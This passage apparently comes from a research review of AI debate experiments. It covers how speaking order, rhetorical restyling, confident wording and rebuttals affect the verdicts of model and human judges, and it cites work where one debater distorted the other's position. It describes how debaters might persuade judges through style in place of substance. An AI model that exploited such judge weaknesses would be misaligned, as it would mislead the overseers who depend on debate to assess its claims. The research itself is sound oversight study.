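*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) encountered a similar problem with speaking order. If the second debater had seen the first debater's argument before writing, swapping the two would have made the exchange incoherent. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write each round at the same time, with access only to earlier rounds. They could then swap the arguments within a round, but later rounds still responded to earlier ones, so only the last round can be changed without affecting any reply.

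No published experiment appears to have changed the style of both sides in whole debate transcripts while keeping their content fixed. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared model judges with human raters on more than 600 debate speeches, but used existing speeches instead of rewrites. The models often ranked the speeches in much the same order as the human raters did but gave them lower scores.

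The detective experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest. They used four stories and 68 debates of six turns each. The first two turns presented facts and were the same in every version of a story. For each rhetorical device, a language model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal and left the other side's turns unchanged.

To keep the exchange coherent, each debater replied to a fixed summary of the opponent's point instead of the opponent's actual words. This also prevented debaters from objecting to their opponent's rhetoric. In some of the debates, one side distorted the other's position and then attacked the distortion. A real opponent could have pointed this out, so the measured effects may be larger than they would be in a live debate.

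The experiment also provides no direct evidence about confident or hesitant debating, because the instructions for the rewrites prohibited changes in certainty.

Speaking order may also have mattered. Readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may instead be due to a difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories.

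An experiment on whole transcripts could take two forms. In the first, researchers would restyle one debater's turns and keep the opponent's replies unchanged, except for removing any that depend on the original wording. This would measure how the judge responds to style. In the second, the opponent would write new replies to the restyled turns, so the result would also include the effect of those replies. If debaters won more often with confident wording in the first form but not in the second, opponents would be correcting for it. Debate training resembles the second form, because each side can respond to what the other writes.

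Some judges may give little weight to those responses. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals that followed the critic's opening left 93.6 to 99.2% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the judge. An opponent who exposes an overconfident claim only in a rebuttal would rarely change these judges' verdicts.
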